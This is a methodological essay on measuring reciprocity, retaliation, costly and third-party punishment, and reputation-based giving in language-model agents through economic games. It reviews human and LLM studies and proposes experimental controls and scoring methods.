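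In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) used dictator games and related tasks to measure both preferences over outcomes and reciprocity in eight models. Most of the models did not act purely out of self-interest, and their responses were consistent with direct reciprocity. Larger GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than smaller ones, while larger Llama models were more self-interested. If baseline generosity changes with model size in this way, two models that return the same amount in a trust game could differ greatly in how much of that amount is due to reciprocity.

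As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run Cox's treatment C on a language model. Testing three versions of the prompt with five gift sizes, at 250 calls per combination, would take 3,750 short calls per model.

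## Measuring the response to harm separately from the response to help

Suppose an agent gives its partner 10 tokens after a neutral act, 12 after a kind one and 2 after an unkind one. Kindness raises its giving by 2 tokens, and unkindness lowers it by 8. If the experimenter codes the three acts as 0, 1 and −1 and fits a straight line, the slope is 5, but agents with very different responses to kindness and unkindness can have the same slope.

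| Agent | After an unkind act | After a neutral act | After a kind act | Reward score | Retaliation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly retaliates | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Mostly rewards | 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Does both equally | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The reward score is what the agent gives after a partner's kind act minus what it gives after a neutral one. The retaliation score is what it gives after a neutral act minus what it gives after an unkind one. A partner that acts unkindly once by mistake receives 8 fewer tokens from the first agent but only 2 fewer from the second.

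The reciprocity index has the same limitation, because it compares how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates with how often it does so after its partner defects, and includes no neutral case. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the closest to a neutral case is the opening round, before the partner has acted. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100 percent of opening rounds, 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated, and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Measured against the opening round, its retaliation score is 95.5 percentage points and its reward score is −7.2.

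A model that always cooperates with strangers cannot treat a helpful partner any better, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is vengeful and ungrateful. The opening round isn't neutral either, since an agent with nine more rounds to play may cooperate to get cooperation in return.

### Choosing the neutral point

The two scores always add up to the difference between the responses to kindness and unkindness, which is 10 tokens for every agent in the table. The choice of neutral point determines how that total is split. Suppose the first agent gives 10 tokens to a partner that had no chance to act, and 7 to one that could have helped and chose not to. If the neutral point is 10, the agent scores 2 for its response to help and 8 for its response to harm. If the neutral point is 7, both scores are 5.

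Experimenters have several candidates for the neutral act:

- The partner had no choice, or a die made the choice for it.
- The partner could have helped or harmed the agent and did neither.
- The agent has never met the partner before.
- The partner did what most people do. By this standard, a trust-game sender who sends $3 of $10 is unkind, because Cox's senders sent about $6 on average.

The best default neutral point is the agent's response to a partner that had no choice, because reciprocity is a response to an act and this partner hasn't performed one. The experimenter should still publish the response to each act, so that readers can recalculate the scores from a different neutral point.

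Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017), in *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, used new partners as the neutral case and also dealt with the problem of limited room. Their 120 students first met 48 partners, half of whom cooperated and half of whom cheated. The students then decided whether to cooperate with each of these partners and with 24 new ones. If A is the rate of cooperation with new partners, the model is

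P(cooperate with a past cooperator) = R₊ + (1 − R₊)·A

P(cooperate with a past cheater) = (1 − R₋)·A.

Solving for the two scores gives

R₊ = (rate with cooperators − A) / (1 − A)

R₋ = (A − rate with cheaters) / A.

Each score is the change in cooperation as a share of the largest change possible. Suppose an agent cooperates with 90 percent of new partners, 95 percent of past cooperators and 45 percent of past cheaters. Its cooperation rises by 5 points out of a possible 10 and falls by 45 out of a possible 90, so R₊ and R₋ are both 0.5. If A, the rate of cooperation with new partners, is 100 percent, R₊ is undefined because cooperation can't rise any further, and the game can't measure reward.

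Bell and colleagues estimated an R₊ of 0.29 and an R₋ of 0.20 for smiling partners, and an R₊ of 0.30 and an R₋ of 0.25 for angry-looking partners. The differences between R₊ and R₋ were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not support the idea that people respond more reliably to cheating than to cooperation.

### The moonlighting game

The trust game lets the first mover be more or less generous, but never harmful. In the moonlighting game, which Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner published in 2000, the first mover can also take. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, used this version:

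1. Both players start with 12 points.
2. The first mover gives the second up to 6 points, takes up to 6, or does neither. The experimenter triples points given but not points taken.
3. The second mover can transfer up to 18 points to the first, or spend up to 6 points on a sanction. Each point spent on a sanction removes 3 from the first mover.

If the first mover takes 6, it has 18 points and the second mover has 6. If the second mover then gives up 3 points to sanction the first mover, the first mover is left with 9 and the second mover with 3. A selfish second mover would do nothing, whatever the first mover did.

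Second movers said how they would respond to each of the 13 possible first moves before learning the actual one. In 33 pairs, the first mover chose the move. In the other 23, the experimenter determined it by rolling two dice in front of each second mover. Falk and colleagues weighted the dice results to match how people had played the game before, and showed these frequencies to second movers in both conditions. Otherwise, students in the dice condition might have been reacting to unfair odds.

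The table shows the average effect of the second mover's response on the first mover's points.

| First move | First mover chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Does neither | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Gives 3 | 2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 | 6.55 | 1.39 |

Responses were much weaker when dice determined the first mover's move. Each extra point given raised the first mover's reward by about 1.2 points when the first mover had chosen the move, and by about 0.3 points when the dice had determined it. The 0.3-point response is some evidence that outcomes matter on their own, though it was only borderline significant.

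Charness's wage experiment found no sign that workers put in extra effort for employers who chose to be generous. Falk and colleagues suggest that differences in kindness may have been too weak a signal in such experiments. They also point out that in some of them, returning a favour increased the players' total earnings, so people who only wanted a larger total would have done it for anyone. In their own game, a reward only moves points from one player to the other.

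A referee reasonably objected that people may get angry about a bad roll only when it happens to them. If so, asking them in advance would understate their response to the dice and exaggerate the importance of intentions.

The same data also show how much the scores depend on the way an experimenter calculates them. The scores for the largest gift and the largest loss are as follows.

| Compared with | Reward score | Retaliation score |
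|---|---|---|
| Leaving the first mover's points unchanged | 6.55 | 8.09 |
| The response when the first mover chose to do neither | 7.43 | 7.21 |
| The response to the same move by dice | 5.16 | 6.66 |

Retaliation is stronger in the first and third rows, and reward is slightly stronger in the second. The comparison changes again if we count what the second movers spent, because a point of harm cost them only a third as much as a point of help. In the individual data, they spent an average of about 7.6 points on rewards after the largest gift and 2.9 on sanctions after the largest loss. Experimenters should therefore report the cost to the agent as well as the effect on the partner.

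Without the dice condition, the schedules can't rule out dislike of inequality as the motive. In this game, a second mover can equalise the final payoffs by returning twice what the first mover gave, or by spending as much on a sanction as the first mover took. One student whose partner chose the first move did this in every row. Those entries could come from equally strong gratitude and revenge, or from caring only about equal payoffs.

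### Rejected ultimatum offers

Fehr and Gächter interpreted rejected ultimatum offers as negative reciprocity, but dislike of inequality could also explain them.

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) separated the effect of an unequal offer from the effect of someone choosing it by having chance determine some of the offers. People accepted unequal offers more often when nobody had chosen them. Falk and colleagues consider the comparison imperfect because people in the human-proposer condition decided both what to offer and what to accept before learning their roles, which may have made them see the proposer's side. Responders to random offers did not make both decisions. Another of Blount's conditions presented fictitious proposers as real, and some participants may have noticed.

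Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept a human proposer in every condition. The proposer chose between two fixed divisions, one of which always gave the proposer 8 points and the responder 2. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders rejected the 8–2 division. When the alternative gave the proposer all 10 points, only 9 percent did. Responders who cared only about final payoffs would have treated the two cases alike, so most of the rejections in the first case were a response to the proposer passing up the equal split.

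Rejecting an unfair offer may not come from the same motive as returning a favour, even if the rejection is a response to the proposer's choice. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, had people play ultimatum, dictator and trust games and a prisoner's dilemma. How readily they rejected unfair offers was unrelated to how much they reciprocated trust or how cooperatively they behaved in the other games. Based partly on what participants said afterwards, Yamagishi and colleagues interpret rejection as a way of refusing an inferior status.

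That interpretation is less certain than the lack of correlation. If people rejected offers mainly because of status, assertive people might reject more of them. *No Robust Association between Static Markers of Testosterone and Facets of Socio-Economic Decision Making* estimated negative reciprocity partly from ultimatum rejections and found no significant relationship with assertiveness. Anger might also explain rejection, and *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* tests whether anger alone is enough. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* argues instead that people reject offers because they prefer the result.

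An AI agent's rejection rate is only weak evidence of negative reciprocity. However, the fixed division of 8 and 2 is easy to put in a prompt, and the change in the rejection rate when the proposer's alternative offer changes is more informative than the rate for either alternative alone.

### One disposition or two

If people who reward kindness also punished unkindness, one score would be enough to measure both. Many theories include an assumption close to this. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so anyone who gives up points to reduce their own lead should also give up points to reduce someone else's lead over them.

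In Falk and colleagues' experiment, 33 students had partners who chose their own moves. Of these students, 13 both rewarded and punished, 7 only rewarded, 5 only punished and 8 followed no clear pattern. Among the 25 with a clear pattern, rewarding did not indicate that a student would also punish, since 13 of the 20 who rewarded also punished, compared with all 5 who never rewarded.

Surveys with far larger samples also find at most a weak relationship between positive and negative reciprocity. In 2009, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues reported a weak correlation between the two in a representative survey of Germans. The Global Preference Survey, published by Armin Falk and colleagues in 2018, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Positively reciprocal people in that survey also tended to be altruistic and trusting, while negative reciprocity was largely separate from these traits. Another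 survey estimate, from 2013, put the correlation between positive and negative reciprocity at 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.016. Correcting for measurement error barely widened the interval, so unreliable questions do not explain the absence of a strong relationship.

Questionnaires record what people say they would do, but experiments also tend to separate the response to help (positive reciprocity) from the response to harm (negative reciprocity). *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found consistent positive reciprocity in two studies but no consistent negative reciprocity. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* reports that earlier research suggests the two may be independent cognitive mechanisms.

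Language models may not share this pattern, and a test for it can mislead because both scores depend on the response to the neutral act, with opposite signs. If a model's neutral average is too high by chance, its reward score will be too low and its retaliation score too high. When all three averages are equally noisy, the errors in the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, so a comparison of many similar models could show a trade-off between reward and retaliation that doesn't exist. Collecting a separate batch of neutral answers for each score removes this correlation.

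### Withdrawing help and paying to harm

An agent can respond to harm by stopping its help, which often increases its own payoff, or by giving up some of its own payoff to harm the partner in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more in the current round, a high retaliation score could come entirely from self-interest.

Self-interest could also produce the scores in Bell and colleagues' experiment. In the second phase, students earned 10 cents for cooperating with a partner who cooperated, lost 10 cents for cooperating with a cheater, and earned nothing for refusing to cooperate. A selfish student who expected partners to behave as before would cooperate with every past cooperator and refuse every past cheater, scoring 1 on both measures. In a small follow-up with 33 students, Bell and colleagues told some of them that the partners' earlier behaviour had been random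 and would not carry over. Among those students, both scores fell almost to zero. This information removed any reason to blame or thank the partners, but it also made their past behaviour useless for prediction, so either change could explain the result.

Guala's *Reciprocity* describes a related dispute about how human cooperation evolved. Theorists of "weak" reciprocity emphasise long-term benefits and ways to deter free riders that require little sacrifice, while theorists of "strong" reciprocity argue that people will also make themselves worse off to punish others, even in one-shot games. Withdrawing cooperation is compatible with both theories, so it can't provide evidence for strong reciprocity.

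The moonlighting game can record the responses to help and to harm if the experimenter keeps them separate. One of the Zurich students transferred 6 points to a first mover who neither gave nor took, 12 to one who gave 6, and nothing to one who took 6. Falk and colleagues' rules accurately class this student as someone who rewards and never sanctions, but the student also withdrew help after a loss. Relative to the neutral case, an experimenter could report 6 points of extra help after the gift, 6 points of withdrawn help after the loss, and no points used to sanction.

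An AI agent that stopped sharing data with an uncooperative partner would score on a measure of withdrawing help. Only an agent that gave up some of its own computing time to disrupt the partner's work would score on a measure of harming others at a loss to itself. If both responses counted toward a single retaliation score, the two agents could not be told apart.

### What language-model studies have measured

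Studies of language models include parts of this measurement. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) reports that in Leng and Yuan's early tests, GPT-4 reciprocated and often retaliated against uncooperative or harmful behaviour. This suggests that GPT-4, now long out of date, had both dispositions, but it does not show how strong each was.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) classifies a model's reciprocal preference as positive, negative or neutral. None of these categories fits an agent that both rewards and punishes strongly, as many of the Zurich students did.

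*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides the closest comparison, because its models could both reward and punish other members of a public goods group. The models' ratios of punishment to reward ranged from 0 to 0.88, compared with 1.66 for people in an earlier experiment. The models preferred rewards, but a ratio doesn't show how much of either they used, or whether the recipients had done anything to deserve it. Punishment also isn't necessarily retaliation. In Teo's public goods games, the punishment agents received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment they gave in the next.

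No published study seems to score a language model's responses to help and harm separately, measuring both from the same neutral act. The moonlighting game would supply both scores with only 2,500 short calls per model. There would be five first moves (taking 6, taking 3, doing neither, giving 3 and giving 6), each in a chosen and a random version, which makes ten prompts with 250 calls each. If answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, each score would have a standard error of about 0.45.

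The prompts would need two changes from the Zurich version. In Zurich, students could go into debt to make a large transfer, and covered any losses from their attendance fee. A model needs a stated reserve of points instead, because otherwise the most it can give will depend on what its partner did. The original game also uses the same numbers for both players' moves, with minus 6 as the most harmful, so an agent that merely copies its partner's number would appear to reward and retaliate. The prompt should have the agent first choose whether to transfer points, remove points or do nothing, and then choose an amount on a different scale from its partner's.

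## Testing costly punishment, including by third parties and of cooperators

In the moonlighting game, the second mover can punish only someone who has affected its own earnings. People also pay to punish strangers who have wronged somebody else (third-party punishment), and some pay to punish people who have been generous. An agent may keep a group cooperating by punishing free riders, but it may stop generous members from contributing if it punishes them.

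### Punishment in groups and by third parties

The group version adds a punishment stage to the public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) had groups of four play this version for ten rounds. After contributing in each round, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

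A few punishment points make free riding unprofitable. When the others all give 20 tokens, a player gains 12 by giving nothing instead of 20, but five punishment points in total from the rest of the group remove 15. But the punisher spends tokens on an improvement that the whole group shares, so a selfish player would leave the punishing to others and never punish in the last round.

Herrmann and colleagues ran the experiment with 16 participant pools around the world. People in some pools punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment usually produces. Weak civic norms and weak rule of law in a country predicted more punishment of high contributors.

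Herrmann and colleagues call the punishment of cooperators antisocial punishment. A punishment counts as antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it includes retaliation by a free rider against cooperators it suspects of punishing it.

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) reports the best-known test of punishment by third parties. One player has 100 points and can share them with a second player who has none. A third player, with 50 points, watches and can pay 1 point to remove 3 from the first. Almost two thirds of third parties punished unequal divisions, and they punished more as the divisions became more unequal. Players who had themselves lost out, like a responder who rejects an unfair ultimatum offer, punished much more heavily than third parties did.

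### Scoring punishment

An agent's average punishment doesn't show whom it punishes, so the experimenter should calculate separate averages for targets who gave less than the agent and targets who gave at least as much. Suppose the agent gave 10 tokens and the other three gave 14, 8 and 11. The table shows how four agents might assign their punishment points.

| Agent | Points to 14, 8 and 11 | Average to lower contributors | Average to equal or higher contributors | Slope on target's contribution |
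|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes those who gave less | 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Punishes everyone | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishes the top contributor | 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Copies each contribution, up to 10 | 10, 8, 10 | 8 | 10 | 0.33 |

The slope in the last column is a common summary, but it can mislead. It is zero both for an agent that punishes everyone and for one that punishes nobody. It can also be positive without any antisocial punishment, for example if an agent gave 20 and punished a member who gave 15 but not one who gave 5.

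To measure sensitivity to price, the experimenter varies the cost of a punishment point while keeping its effect on the target the same, then compares how often the agent punishes at low and high costs. The costs tested should include widely different values above zero, since free punishment involves no sacrifice.

Testing for retaliation requires comparing how much an agent punishes after two histories that differ only in whether it lost tokens to punishment in the previous round. A correlation between punishment received and punishment given is weaker evidence, because some groups may punish more than others, and their members would then both receive and give more punishment even without retaliation.

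### Who the Qwen models punish

Teo added a punishment stage, with the same prices, to the games played by Qwen 2.5 models. The results below are for the instruction-tuned models given the neutral description of the game. The slopes relate the punishment a player received to that player's contribution.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
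|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Punishment slightly lowered final contributions at every model size. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, it raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more, while the 32B model tended to punish low contributors more. This targeting did not change steadily with size, and the slopes also shifted substantially when Teo called the sanction a "fee" or "points". Teo treats the targeting result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

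Copying could produce positive slopes like these. The prompt lists each member's contribution right after their name, and the model must then give each member a number from 0 to 10, so a small model that repeats what it has just read would assign more points to bigger contributors. Stating how many tokens each member kept instead would test this, because a model that copies would then punish low contributors more. The experimenter should also ask the model how many tokens a member loses if it receives 2 points (the answer is 6), in case the model is treating points as a reward.

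The near-zero retaliation correlations are very weak evidence for Teo's conclusion that the models don't strike back after being punished, as people sometimes do. The published punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions and omits any punishment the agent received earlier, so an agent inclined to retaliate would have had no information that it had been punished.

The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read a number in a reply. Teo accepts that the true level of punishment may be higher but expects little effect on the slopes. The effect depends on how many replies were unreadable, which the draft doesn't report. If a fifth were unreadable at random, every slope would be a fifth too close to zero. If unreadable replies were more common when contributions were very unequal, for instance because the model then wrote longer answers, the slopes could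 be off in either direction. Unreadable replies should count as missing, and the results should report how many there were.

### Third parties and slightly unequal splits

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of third-party punishment by language models. One player proposes how to split 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points decides whether to punish the proposer. The splits range from 15:15 to 20:10, and the cost of punishing ranges from 0 to 9 points. With 6 splits and 10 costs, each observer makes 60 decisions, each about a new pair of players. Punishment always reduces the proposer's earnings to zero, so the observer can't choose how severely to punish.

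Across two studies, Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents. The agents came from only four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), each of which played as 1,017 personas based on the human participants in the main study. The large number of agents makes the estimates precise for these four models but not representative of other models.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person had a 30 percent chance of punishing, o3-mini would have an 83 percent chance and DeepSeek-R1 a 95 percent chance. The published figures for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent. The reported odds ratio is 8.4, but the regression coefficient beside it implies a ratio of about 90 million, which would mean that the model almost always punished.

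People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost rose. The models mostly accepted 15:15 splits and punished far more often at 16:14, but their punishment rates then changed little up to 20:10. They also responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did. However, nine points were worth only 0.09 yuan to the human participants, or about one US cent, so people might be much more sensitive to a cost that mattered to them.

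The jump at 16:14 helps rule out some motives. Punishing that proposer leaves the two players with 0 and 14 points instead of 16 and 14, so an observer who wanted them to have similar amounts would not do it. Envy doesn't fit either, because an observer who resented anyone with more than its own 10 points would have punished the 15:15 proposers too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a learned rule to punish unfairness, adjusting it little for the circumstances.

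*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found more variety among models. It used nearly the same 60 decisions with five models and 54 adults. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits almost regardless of the cost, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rarely punished at all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to the human pattern. The GPT-3.5 result is hard to reconcile with the reversed response to cost that Liu and colleagues found in that model, which suggests that its behavior depends heavily on details of the prompt.

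### How asking about emotions changes the answer

In the main study, Liu and colleagues asked every participant and agent to report an emotional state before deciding, using two numbers from −100 to 100, one for how positive or negative the emotion was and one for how intense it was. In a second study without these questions, punishment fell.

They estimate that asking about emotions roughly doubled the odds of punishment in people and in o3-mini. It multiplied the odds by about 5 in DeepSeek-R1, about 11 in DeepSeek-V3, and far more in GPT-3.5. The comparison between people and models isn't exact, because the people in the second study made fewer decisions and saw more unequal splits.

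The main study therefore probably overstates how much more three of the models punish than people do. For GPT-3.5, the extra effect of the emotion questions (4.46 in log-odds) is larger than the whole gap between it and people in the main study (3.55), so without those questions it might not have punished more than people.

Liu and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written "−80" about a proposal is likely to continue with an answer that fits. The study has a good control for the possibility that any extra question would have the same effect. Some human participants reported the answers to simple sums on the same grid instead of their emotions, and they punished no more than usual. But the paper reports this control only for people, and it would be at least as useful for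 models.

An experimenter who wants to know how often an agent punishes should ask only for the decision. Questions about emotions, fairness or reasons can go in a separate set of calls, and comparing the two sets shows how much those questions change the rate of punishment.

### Punishing in public and in private

People may punish to look trustworthy. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested this motive in GPT-4o agents, using an experiment that Jillian Jordan and colleagues ran with people in 2016. The agent watches someone keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that person. It then plays a trust game with a newcomer. In the public version, the newcomer knows whether the agent punished. In the private version, the newcomer doesn't, and the agent knows this.

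Agents without personas punished every time, even with fairly random sampling. When Cross and colleagues then gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities and had them think about what their partner was like, they punished 64.8 percent of the time in public and 48.9 percent in private.

The difference of about 16 points, a quarter of the public rate, is good evidence that these agents responded to having an audience. Cross and colleagues attribute the punishment that remained in private to a genuine preference for enforcing fairness, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Before each decision, the agent had to describe its approach to trust and fairness as opposed to maximising its own payoff, as part of the persona step. Like the emotion questions, this could change the decision it was meant to explain. The agents may also have been acting out their assigned characters.

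The person the agent watched was selfish in every run, so an agent that chooses "punish" regardless of what the person does would also have punished 100 percent of the time. Runs in which the person shares half of the $10 would show whether the agents without personas were responding to selfishness.

### Choosing to be in a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group whose members could not. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the 92.9 percent figure covers only the final rounds.

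| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% | 1.66 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0.06 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 | 13.7 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 100% | 0.71 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 | 14.9 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 | 5.4 |

Joining the group with sanctions doesn't measure willingness to punish. GPT-4o almost always joined it, then gave out almost no punishments compared with rewards. It could have joined for the rewards, or because it expected others to contribute more there. Some agents may also have misread the payoffs. Members of both groups appear to have received 20 extra tokens for the second stage, but a reworded version of the prompt mentions them only for the group with sanctions.

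*Corrupted by Reasoning* also varied the price of punishment in single runs with two models. When the price rose from 1 token to 3, Llama's contributions hardly changed (18.5 tokens), while o1-mini's fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The paper doesn't report whether the agents bought less punishment at the higher price.

The agents explained each sanctioning decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. In the most cooperative models, 85 percent of explanations mentioned encouraging cooperation and 35 percent mentioned moral considerations. There was a category for avoiding retaliation but none for retaliating, so the sorting could not have identified revenge separately. The data could still show revenge, because these agents, unlike Teo's, saw how much punishment they had received in earlier rounds. They could not have targeted a particular punisher, though, because the players' labels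 changed every round.

### Separating the motives

The same payment to reduce someone's earnings can have several explanations, and each one predicts a different response when the experimenter changes the situation.

| Explanation | Whom the agent should punish | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a norm | People who chose to break it | Have a die choose the split |
| Building a reputation | Norm breakers, if others will find out | Make the decision private |
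| Spite | Anyone, if it improves the agent's relative position | Make a punishment cost as much as it removes |
| Retaliation | People it suspects of having punished it | Vary the punishment it received |
| Role-play | Whoever its persona or the wording suggests | Remove the persona and the word "punish" |

The die is the most useful of these controls, but none of the five language-model studies seems to have included it. If a die produced a 20:10 split, the first player has done nothing wrong, so an agent that enforces norms should not punish that player, while an agent that simply punishes whoever has more still would.

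An agent could also enforce a norm too crudely, by insisting on equal shares regardless of who earned what. In the game Liu and colleagues used, the two players earn their 30 points together by solving problems. If the prompt added that the first player had solved 16 of the 30 problems and the second 14, a 16:14 split would match their work, and an agent that punished it would be making this mistake.

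Spite here means wanting to be ahead of others. When a punishment costs 1 token and removes 3, the punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the target. If it costs 1 and removes 1, the gap stays the same, so a spiteful agent has no reason to pay, while an agent that wants to penalise free riding still might. *Corrupted by Reasoning* included this variation but again didn't report how much the agents punished. A second check is whether agents punish fair partners, and the models' low punishment of 15:15 proposers already counts against indiscriminate spite in that game.

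Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model without an assigned persona may still be imitating the "fair-minded observer" of published experiments. Neutral wording helps ("you may pay 2 points to reduce the first player's points by 6"), and so does a setting unlike the original game, such as one where agents share computing time. If an agent punishes only when the prompt assigns it a character, the result shows only how it plays that character.

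A basic third-party test could cross four factors: an equal or unequal split, a split chosen by a player or a die, a public or private decision, and a low or high cost. With 200 fresh calls for each of the 16 resulting prompts, the difference between any two punishment rates would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. None of the five studies used a model released after May 2025, so even a simple version of this test would be informative about current models.

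## Testing whether agents respond to reputation

A third party that dislikes how someone behaved can refuse to help them later instead of paying to punish them. It can also favour people who have been generous to others. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. It depends on reputation, because the third party has to learn how someone treated other people.

Researchers usually use the donation game to test whether agents respond to reputation. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. For example, the donor might give up 2 points so that the recipient gains 6. Players then change partners, and no two players ever meet again, so the donor can't be repaying an earlier favour from this recipient or hoping for one later. If the donor helps some recipients and not others, it may be responding to how they treated other players.

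The recipient makes no decision in this game, which also makes the results easier to interpret. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a partner with a bad record may do so because it expects the partner to defect again. This can't explain a donor's choice, because the recipient has no move to predict.

### Rules for judging a donor

In this literature, a social norm is a rule for deciding whether a donor deserves a good or bad reputation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest one, image scoring, in 1998. Helping improves a donor's reputation and refusing damages it, whoever the recipient is. Other norms also take the recipient's reputation into account. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares the four norms shown in the table.

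| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern-judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose Ana refuses to help someone with a good reputation, so all four norms label her bad. Ben then refuses to help Ana. Image scoring now labels Ben bad too, but simple standing still labels him good because Ana was already bad when he refused her.

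The difference matters to Cal, who meets Ben next. If Cal uses image scoring and refuses Ben, Cal also gets a bad reputation, so one selfish act by Ana can give bad reputations to a chain of people who were only reacting to it. Image scoring also gives donors who care about their own reputation a reason to help Ana, which lets her free ride.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched more widely, for norms that also consider the donor's own reputation. Such a norm rates the donor good or bad in each of eight situations (two donor reputations, two recipient reputations and two actions), so there are 2⁸ or 256 possible norms. Eight of them, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation especially well. Under all eight, donors earn a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad one by refusing, whatever their own reputation was before, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.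 These rules fix the rating in five of the eight situations and leave three open, which gives 2³ or eight norms. Simple standing and stern-judging are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because under both a good donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation.

### Measuring how an agent treats good and bad recipients

An agent might call Ben selfish and help him anyway, so judging others and acting on the judgement need separate tests. The basic measure for acting is

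discrimination = P(gives | recipient has a good reputation) − P(gives | recipient has a bad reputation).

The experimenter should assign the recipients' reputations at random. In a live population, bad reputations may become more common in later rounds, just as donors are giving less for some other reason. An agent that ignored reputation would then still seem to discriminate. A prompt might read:

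> You can pay 2 of your points to give another participant 6 points. You will never meet this participant again, and nobody else will learn what you decide. When this participant last had the same choice, it did not pay. Do you pay?

In the other version, the participant paid. Both records can come from games that other agents really played, and the experimenter randomly chooses which one the donor sees.

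The experimenter then repeats the test, this time including the reason for the refusal. One version adds "The participant it refused had helped someone the round before", and the other replaces "had helped" with "had refused to help". The table shows how often several agents would give.

| Agent | Recipient helped | Recipient refused, no reason given | Recipient refused a helper | Recipient refused a refuser |
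|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses image scoring | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the recipient's last act | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses simple standing | 100% | Depends on what it assumes | 0% | 100% |
| An invented, less tidy agent | 90% | 30% | 20% | 85% |

The invented agent's discrimination score is 0.6. Its giving changes by 65 percentage points depending on the reason supplied for a refusal, so it distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones, as simple standing does. It gives to 30 percent of recipients whose refusals are unexplained, as though it assumed that about 15 percent of such refusals were justified (20 + 0.15 × 65 is about 30). As in the punishment test, 200 calls per version should be enough.

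Image scoring and copying produce identical rows, so an experimenter who sees that pattern needs the controls for imitation described earlier, such as a prompt that shows an unrelated participant's record instead of the recipient's.

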